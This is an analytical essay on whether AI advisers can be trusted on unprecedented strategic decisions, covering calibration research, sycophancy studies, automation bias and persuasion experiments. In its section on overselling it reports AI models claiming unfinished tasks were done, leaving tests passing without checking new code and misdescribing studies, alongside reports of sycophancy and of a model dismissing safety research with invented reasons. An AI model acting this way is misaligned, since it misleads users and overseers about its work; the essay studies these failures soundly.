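A cleaner approach is to train a model only on old text, as Finnveden suggested for long-range forecasts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with about seven billion parameters whose training text ends in that year. When the researchers gave it descriptions of historical events, it assigned increasingly low probabilities to those after 1913, while a modern model's probabilities changed much less over time. This suggests that the 1913 model learned little about later events. Researchers could now ask such a model how likely a general European war was.

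A poor answer would be hard to interpret, though, because usable text from before 1914 is scarce and the model is therefore far less capable than the ones leaders use today. He, Lv and colleagues also trained models on text up to fixed dates, and in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) they treat the results as a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be without leaks. Leaks may not matter much in some subjects. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they caused only a modest bias when models predicted stock returns from news. But stock returns have decades of precedents, so a model can do well on them without being able to handle a new kind of question.

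### Human forecasters lack precedents too

A leader who distrusts AI on these questions can ask human advisers, but they haven't lived through the transition either, and their record at forecasting AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

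Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. AI forecasters did no better. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best of them, like the best human forecasters, gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

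Todd's account of these errors shows how hard it can be to choose a reference class. In early 2025, AI progress had recently sped up, and nobody knew whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the slower one. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. As in the example of the pause, choosing a midpoint reduced the error but didn't remove it.

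Todd also misjudged the scale of benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. It represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made better forecasts. Forecasters can learn quickly from their mistakes because new benchmark scores come out every few months, but a government deciding whether to leave a treaty may not get to try again.

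Short-range forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, but most of the other forecasts were fairly close. AI's own forecasts are also most accurate over short periods and on questions with clear answers.

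The lack of precedents is therefore a weak reason to prefer human forecasters to AI. A leader who consulted a panel of superforecasters instead of AI in 2025 would have received badly mistaken advice about how soon AI would transform mathematics. But matching human forecasters is a low standard for advice on a decision that can't be reversed, and both human and AI advisers should say when an estimate rests on a doubtful comparison.

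### When the question is in the wrong terms

Some new questions are combinations of familiar parts. No state has signed a treaty to limit AI training, but states have inspected one another's weapons sites, and economists have studied how firms behave when breaking a rule is profitable. An adviser can use this evidence to predict how such a treaty would work, much as an engineer can estimate whether an unusual bridge will stand. AI may become very good at this, because it can draw on some knowledge of every part and work through thousands of scenarios with little effort.

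Other questions depend on a concept that no longer fits, and then more data can just make a wrong answer more precise. Suppose one company has 2,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run 20,000 AI researchers, while a second has 1,000 human researchers and enough to run 100,000 AI researchers. A head of government asks an AI adviser which company will have the better AI in a year. If AI does most of the research, the answer is probably the second company. But an adviser that learned from decades of writing about technology companies could easily count only the human researchers and pick the first.

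The question about the pause could have the same problem. If companies stop training new models but use the idle chips to run AI researchers, the pause will technically hold while research speeds up. An adviser who was nearly certain of the pause holding would then get an excellent Brier score, because the score measures how well the forecast matched the outcome. But the head of government needed to know whether AI development would slow down.

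Wrong concepts can survive for a long time if people keep adjusting them to fit the evidence. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe added extra circles to the planets' paths to match their observations. The work was laborious, and the growing complexity gave some astronomers a reason to look for a better model. AI could make such adjustments almost effortless. If a finance ministry's AI adjusts an economic model whenever new figures don't fit it, officials may never see the discrepancies that would have made them doubt the model.

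AI might also find better concepts than people have. Its recent proofs contain ideas that mathematicians had missed for decades, though a new way of thinking about strategy is harder to check than a proof. An AI adviser would also have to recognise when the user's question needs changing. A head of government who asks for the chance that a pause will hold can get a number from a model, with no warning that the word "pause" leaves out most of what matters.

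In an essay on the nature of philosophy, Dai suggests that philosophy is how people cope with novel situations. When existing rules give no answer or conflicting answers, people can step back and ask what they were trying to achieve or what their words should mean. On this view, an adviser that is weak at philosophy will be least reliable on questions without precedent, even if it has an excellent record on familiar ones.

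A commenter who discussed philosophy with Dai was less hopeful about what it can achieve. The commenter thought that people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback and then try them on philosophical problems. For example, a gambler with inconsistent odds can be made to lose whatever happens, and philosophers turned this idea into a test of rational belief. This approach sometimes works, but the commenter expected errors to grow as people move further from the situations in which they tested the rule. Dai doubted the theory because it didn't match Dai's experience working on decision theory. If the commenter is right, even an AI that is good at philosophy will become less reliable as the transition moves further from anything people have experienced.

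## Why might a wrong answer sound certain and suit the leader?

An AI adviser that can't tell whether a pause will hold could say so, and the head of government would know to look for better evidence. Training often discourages that reply. It can reward a confident guess, agreement with the user, or a report that makes poor work look finished. A developer may also have its own reasons to prefer some answers. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the rest, since a model that never flatters anyone can still be overconfident.

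### Why guessing pays

Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave some.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60 of them but are uncertain about the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

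Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser's score falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

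Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also creates an incentive to guess, because a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a reward only by guessing. If 2 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of −0.125, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes both less likely.

Training on human preferences also pushes models toward sounding certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. In the earlier example, the crisp but wrong memo beat the careful one, and a model trained on that preference would learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

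### Does stated confidence mean anything?

Two common ways to measure a model's confidence are asking it for a percentage and reading the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, those might be 60% for A and 30% for B. These internal probabilities match accuracy better than the stated percentages do, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*. If so, the percentage a model gives the user leaves out some of the uncertainty in its internal probabilities.

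*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage a model gives for its confidence is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often it is right when it expresses the same confidence. The paper also notes that models judge their own reliability less well on unfamiliar questions, the kind a leader will ask during the transition.

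A model's internal probabilities are hard to use for strategic advice. Companies often don't reveal them, and a model can word the claim that a rival is cheating in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording isn't the probability of the claim. Repeating the question to see whether the answer changes is a cruder substitute, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The newest results on stated confidence vary greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with a human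 volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models.

Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better when it reasoned for longer. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the improvement may come from giving more correct answers.

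Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When it had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, so its confidence did not help identify the wrong ones.

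Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it had only the relevant documents, the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. When the same documents were among many irrelevant ones, average confidence for such answers was 93.5% and accuracy was 88.9%.

The gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller than it looks, because the program that marked the answers rejected some correct ones over their wording. Across all six models that Sánchez tested, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisionally correcting the marking reduced that share to about 50%.

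Some new models are well calibrated on some questions, but a model isn't necessarily well calibrated just because it is new. A leader also can't learn much from either test about a model's calibration on strategic questions. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing can sensibly give each option a 25% chance. There is no such default for whether a rival will cheat, and saying 50% would be a serious mistake if rivals cheat in only one case in ten.

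### The cost of more "I don't know"

Developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by training models on mathematics problems and other questions. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the size of the reward determines the trade-off between making fewer errors and answering more questions correctly.

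If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.9, a model scores better by saying "I don't know" than by answering a question it has an 85% chance of getting right. That might suit a leader about to do something irreversible, but it would be useless to an aide who wants a list of possible explanations for a rival's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error could do, which varies by user and task, so they suggest that each question state how confident the model must be to answer.

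Too little confidence can also cause harm. Suppose a government will move its forces only if the chance of an attack is at least 70%. An adviser that puts the chance at 60% when the evidence supports 80% will leave it unprepared. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of ConfidenceBench's categories. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this better than overconfidence for most uses, and they are probably right.

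### How approval teaches agreement

A sycophantic adviser tends to be wrong in the direction its user already favours, while an overconfident one might be wrong in any direction. People give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to agree with them. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* gives the example of a model telling an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

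A developer can cause this unintentionally. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively, even though OpenAI's published specification discouraged flattery. OpenAI said the causes included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, *SpecEval*, 2025).

Leaders often reveal the answer they want. TechTarget gives the hypothetical example of a chief executive who asks a model to justify buying a fast-growing company, not to evaluate the purchase. An advocate of the deal has selected the evidence, and the model produces a number that looks precise. A head of government who asks for "the evidence that our rival is cheating" makes a similar request. The model can answer accurately and still leave out every sign that the rival is complying.

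Even a plain statement of opinion can change a model's answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that added sentences such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. When the belief was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 64% of the time on average. A leader who gets their own hunch back may mistake it for independent analysis and so count the same opinion twice.

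### What flattery does to certainty

Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a head of government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is cheating, and the adviser produces five accurate intelligence reports, each twice as likely to turn up if the rival is cheating than if it isn't. A leader who treats them as a fair sample doubles the odds five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, and ends up 97% sure. But if the adviser searched for reports that fit the leader's suspicion, and would have found five whether or not the rival was cheating, the leader should still put the chance at 50%.

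Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by having 557 people play a game with GPT-5.1. The players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. The chatbot supplied further examples that fit the rule. A player who suspects the rule is "numbers that go up by two" can't tell from 8-10-12 whether that guess is right, because the sequence fits both rules.

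Only 5.9% of players with the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated players' confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic. But the game gives a chatbot no chance to supply facts or arguments, which is most of what an adviser does. GPT-5.1 may also have picked obvious sequences out of habit rather than from a tendency to please.

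*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment closer to real advice. Its 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to contribute to a shared fund. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

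Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. It probably brought people closer together because its answers contained enough new information to outweigh their slant. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Even a version instructed to be much more sycophantic did not push people further apart than having no chatbot, although it did less to bring them together.

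Participants' confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, where they had some reason to feel surer. It rose almost as much, by 0.12, on tasks that depended on their own preferences, where nobody could check whether their decisions had improved. Most strategic decisions are closer to the preference tasks.

A president also differs from these participants in ways that could matter. The participants were deciding about small sums in an unfamiliar task, so a chatbot could easily raise something they hadn't considered. A president who has spent months defending a policy has heard most of the arguments and has more to lose by changing course.

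Older evidence of harm from sycophantic AI is weaker than it first appears. Batista and Griffiths report that a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study's standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that the shifts came from models set up to be especially sycophantic or the opposite.

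### Have newer models stopped flattering?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more flattery. That is evidence that competition is not making the problem steadily worse, but it doesn't show that developers have solved it. In the failing-investment experiment described earlier, models never backed the vice-president's wish to spend more, which suggests that agreement also depends heavily on the situation.

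Users may do little to push developers to reduce sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants couldn't tell a highly sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one, and they rated both as helpful. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people dislike flattery only when it's obvious enough to notice.

The Asser Institute suggests penalising models during training for answers that conform to the user's views, and teaching military users about the problem. But leaders are sometimes right, and a model penalised whenever it agrees may learn to invent objections. A leader who gets objections to everything will soon ignore all of them, including the valid ones.

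An adviser that looks for evidence without regard to the leader's opinion may be a better remedy than one that disagrees with it. In Batista and Griffiths' game, 14.1% of players found the rule when their chatbot was instructed to choose examples that contradicted their guesses, half the rate among players who got random examples. A contrarian adviser still lets the leader's opinion determine what evidence to show.

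AI could instead break up groupthink by criticizing the leader's preferred plan or checking that staff have considered the main alternatives, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis of AI and crisis decisions. A chatbot has no career to protect, so it could raise an objection that an ambitious aide would keep quiet about. But someone has to ask for objections, or the developer has to make raising them the default.

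### When a model oversells its work

Suppose a head of government tells an AI to read 400 intelligence reports, test three explanations for a rival's behaviour and write a memo. The AI could skip the hardest part and still write that it had completed everything. The memo's confident conclusion would then depend on work the AI hadn't done.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this pattern in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, difficult tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. In one case, Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to a new way of running. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without checking the new functions. The model presented this as a deliberate choice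 to keep the program compatible with older code.

The models rarely lied when asked directly. When the researcher asked whether they had completed all the instructions, the models usually admitted at once that they hadn't. This suggests an easy check for a leader's staff, though somebody has to think to ask. Having a second AI review the work also helped, but the first model's glowing account of its own work often misled the reviewer.

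The researcher's main explanation is that training on hard-to-check tasks rewards work that looks successful. If a grader notices failed attempts but not skipped steps, a model scores higher by skipping a difficult step than by trying it and failing. This can happen without outright deception, and the researcher doubts that the models were deliberately planning to mislead. The result resembles slop, except that the misleading part is the model's account of what it did.

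This account rests largely on one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher was also pushing the models close to their limits, often running them unsupervised for long periods, and says that ordinary programming work would show fewer problems. Some colleagues reported less overselling from OpenAI's coding agent.

Later evidence is thin. Sánchez describes one case from September 2026, when Fable 5 was helping prepare the paper that tested it. In the same confident tone, the model gave accurate tables of results and three unfounded claims about how the study worked. It admitted the error after Sánchez checked the documents. This shows that the problem can still occur in a newer model, but not how often.

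Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5, though the researcher saw it cheat more, possibly because the tasks had changed. The researcher gave about a 70% chance that overselling and the related problems would be much rarer within a year, on tasks just as hard for the models of that time. But they thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, which is true of most strategic advice.

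The remedies also had drawbacks. A thorough checklist made Opus 4.5 more likely to finish, but it made Opus 4.6 waste so much time on the steps that its overall performance fell. Asking for criticism could also backfire. When the researcher told a model to look for issues in a piece of work, the model sometimes responded as though the request implied there was one, and in one case it produced repeated questions about where the issue was.

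### What the developer would like the model to say

AI companies' incentive to train away their models' concerns about AI development is partly financial, since a model that tells ministers the whole industry should slow down could cost the company that sells it a great deal of money. The company could reward calmer answers until the model consistently gave lower estimates of the danger, without having to make it lie, and a user would see nothing unusual.

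A modest change in the adviser's estimate could alter a decision. In the earlier model of an AI race, the threshold was a 10% chance of doom. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 20%, but training has lowered the adviser's estimate to 5%. A leader who believes the adviser will conclude that building is the better choice even if the rival pauses.

There is no good public evidence that a company has done this. Grok's change of behaviour in July 2025 shows that an owner can alter a chatbot's political answers, and the GPT-4o episode shows that a company can shift a model's answers by accident, but neither case involved advice about AI policy. In the closest report, an anecdote in the Redwood Research post, an earlier Anthropic model invented poor reasons for dismissing a line of safety research. The researcher briefly tried to reproduce this with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and couldn't. Even if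 the anecdote is accurate, it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the model to do this.

Outsiders could look for such a bias more systematically. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models, all now old, against their developers' published specifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's specification 84% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. Newer large models often complied less than older ones from the same company. A similar audit could check whether models follow a commitment to be impartial about AI regulation. It should use another company's model as the judge, because two of the three judge models in the study slightly favoured their own answers.

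Another test would be to ask a model about a dangerous technology made by AI companies and then about an equally dangerous one made by drug companies. If it recommended strict rules only for the drug companies, that would suggest a bias toward AI companies. Comparing successive versions of a model would show whether its warnings were becoming milder. Without that comparison, it's impossible to say whether newer models are more or less biased.

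But a milder answer wouldn't prove bad intent. Training text includes a lot of science fiction about murderous machines, and a developer might reasonably correct for it. Investigators would probably need the company's training records to tell such a correction from a cover-up.

A company can most simply avoid accusations of bias by training its models to present both sides of every dispute about AI policy. That would protect users from propaganda, but it could also hide a warning. A head of government who asked whether to start a crash programme would get a balanced list of arguments, even if the evidence strongly favoured one side.

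## Would leaders and their institutions catch the error?

In experiments, people with military training reject most of an AI's wrong answers when they can check the answers against information in front of them. Leaders can rarely check strategic advice this way. AI is also more persuasive than champion debaters, and people who talk to it struggle to tell which of its claims are accurate.

Users can trust AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A government therefore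 can't solve the problem just by teaching its staff to distrust AI.

### Tests on soldiers and managers

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from three features, such as the shape of its tail. Each cadet answered, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

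The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This is probably too high, since only about half of the trials had correct advice and people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experiment described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The comparison also left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was hidden and nobody could verify the answer by looking. Those rounds are closer to the situation of a head of government reading a memo about a rival's intentions.

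In the two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no automation bias and that more detailed information closed the gap in approval, but warns against relying on a single study. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI aid's data entirely.

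A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) suggested that soldiers may be more careful when researchers are watching. The commenter pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong, so what happens in practice is still disputed.

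Managers did worse on a question closer to strategy. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 executives and managers to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. Half could then question ChatGPT, and half discussed the forecast with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. The others became more cautious and more accurate. The result on accuracy owes something to luck, since everyone predicted one share over one month and the optimists would have done better if the price had soared. The increase in confidence is harder to attribute to luck.

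### Why people stop checking

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to trust it too much than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months could therefore be more prone to automation bias than a colleague who has never tried one.

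A record of good answers also makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because nearly every check of a very accurate adviser finds nothing wrong. If one memo in 200 contains a serious error, an official who checks one memo a week will take almost four years, on average, to find the first, and may well have stopped checking by then.

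Workload has a similar effect. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 targets in a year and an AI that finds 50 in a day. A review team with 2,000 working hours a year can spend 20 hours on each of the analysts' targets but less than seven minutes on each of the AI's. A foreign ministry that asks an AI for ten memos where it used to commission one from its staff will also have less time to check each memo.

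### Persuasion by a sincere adviser

The West Point cadets saw only a short verdict, but a chatbot also argues for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations, most of them about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The people being persuaded were ordinary survey participants, so the study doesn't show how far AI would move a foreign minister.

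The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered much less, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

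These effects fade. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would protect a leader who waits before acting, but not one who withdraws from a treaty the same week.

Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

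Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an open conversation with it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to politics. Both points are less reassuring about leaders, because a leader who asks an AI for a recommendation and its reasons has chosen to hear the argument.

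An AI adviser can change people's minds without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference in effect from an AI told to persuade. The effect was much smaller when the AI tried to persuade without evidence. An honest adviser that is wrong about a rival can therefore be very convincing, because it will present a long list of facts, many of them true, that seem to support its conclusion.

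People also resist AI less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they assumed that an AI's position was fixed. A leader who did the same would be more likely to miss weak assumptions, which objections often expose.

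Some defences against persuasion don't apply to sincere mistakes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie were about as able to increase belief in conspiracy theories as to reduce it. Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. But an adviser that is honestly mistaken is already trying to be accurate, so the instruction would change little.

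Persuasiveness is still useful when the advice is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser is right 90% of the time. When it is dull, leaders follow 60% of its good advice and 30% of its bad advice. When it is persuasive, they follow 95% of the good and 90% of the bad. Over 100 decisions, persuasiveness leads them to follow 31.5 more pieces of good advice and 6 more pieces of bad advice. This is worthwhile unless the harm from following bad advice is more than about five times the benefit of following good advice. The harm is usually below that threshold for routine policy, but it could be far above it for an irreversible decision about war or advanced AI.

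### Should a leader defer to a better judge?

Philosophers disagree about how a person should use advice from a source more reliable than themselves. According to preemptionism, a view associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the source's verdict should replace the person's own reasons. According to the total evidence view, the verdict should count as one reason among others, though perhaps a very strong one. Lange (2025) defends the total evidence view for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*.

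The case for preemptionism rests on the adviser's track record. If the adviser is right more often than the leader, the leader is more likely to be wrong than right each time they overrule it. Giving any weight to the leader's own weaker judgement seems only to make the decision less reliable.

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose the adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind and the leader about 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

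(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%.

When the leader and the adviser agree, the chance that both are right is about 95%. When they disagree, a leader who weighs both opinions will still side with the adviser every time, as a preemptionist would. But the preemptionist ignores the disagreement and remains 90% confident, while the other leader's confidence drops to 79%. A 21% chance of error may be too high for leaving a treaty that the country can't rejoin, and the leader could ask for inspections first.

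Lange thinks that preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human experts. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns the listener, but an AI often shows no such signs. Users may also assume that an AI with a good record has already considered whatever they know. Lange would have people defer to a reliable AI unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question is outside the area in which the AI has proved itself
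- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable source disagrees
- the user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

The last condition would cover a head of government who learned something in a private conversation with the rival's leader.

AI advisers have no track record on nearly any of the decisions that matter most in the transition to advanced AI. Leaders have no track record on these decisions either, so a leader who refuses to defer to the AI still has to weigh two unproven opinions, the AI's and their own.

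People may also be bad at weighing an AI's advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. This supports preemptionism on questions where the AI has a long record of being right. On unprecedented questions, it is a reason to get help with the weighing from people who have not yet read the AI's answer.

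### Five advisers, one mistake

A leader might hope to catch errors by asking several AI advisers and averaging their estimates. This works only as far as they make different mistakes. If each of *n* advisers has an error with variance *s*², and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, the variance of the average is

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The second term shrinks as the leader adds advisers, but *r* does not. With five advisers, the variance falls to 0.20*s*² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.84*s*² if the correlation is 0.8. If each adviser's estimate of the chance that a rival is cheating is typically 20 percentage points off, the average of five estimates would be about 9 points off with independent errors and about 18 points off with a correlation of 0.8. Even a thousand advisers with that correlation could not bring the variance below 0.8*s*², and a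 leader could easily mistake their close agreement for confirmation.

Adding one person who makes different mistakes helps more than adding four more models of this kind. Suppose a staff analyst's errors are independent of the AI's but have twice the variance. Averaging the analyst's estimate with a single model's, with double weight on the model's, cuts the variance to about 0.67*s*². The analyst loses this advantage by asking the same AI before forming a view.

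Leading models give similar strategic advice to businesses. The Profit Elevator's *The Wrong Question* describes a study, reported in Harvard Business Review, that ran more than 15,000 trials on seven either-or choices. The models broadly agreed on six. For example, they recommended a distinctive, high-value product over low prices, and long-term earnings over quarterly ones. They were split only on whether to exploit an existing market or enter a new one, though DeepSeek's latest model also differed from the others by recommending competition with rivals over collaboration. Details about the company hardly changed the advice, so the models were apparently repeating fashionable ideas about management.

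Similar answers don't necessarily contain similar errors, because the shared advice may be right. To measure *r*, researchers would need to know how far each answer was from the truth, which nobody knows for most strategic choices. Models also disagree more about international crises. Elbaum and Panter note substantial variation between models in an early war simulation, and newer models gave opposite advice on arms control in Jensen and colleagues' tests. A ministry that consults five models therefore can't assume that their opinions are identical or that they are independent.

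Human staff may share some of the models' errors. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises research by the finance professor Clifton Green and colleagues, who found that language models, like people, are too optimistic, too confident and too quick to assume that a trend will continue. Asking people as well as AI therefore helps least with mistakes that both tend to make.

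### When rivals ask the same model

Two rival governments might use the same AI adviser, or models that make the same mistakes. Suppose each government asks its adviser whether the other is cheating on a treaty that both are keeping, and each has a 10% chance of getting a false warning. If the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one government gets a false warning and a 1% chance that both do. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, both chances are 10%.

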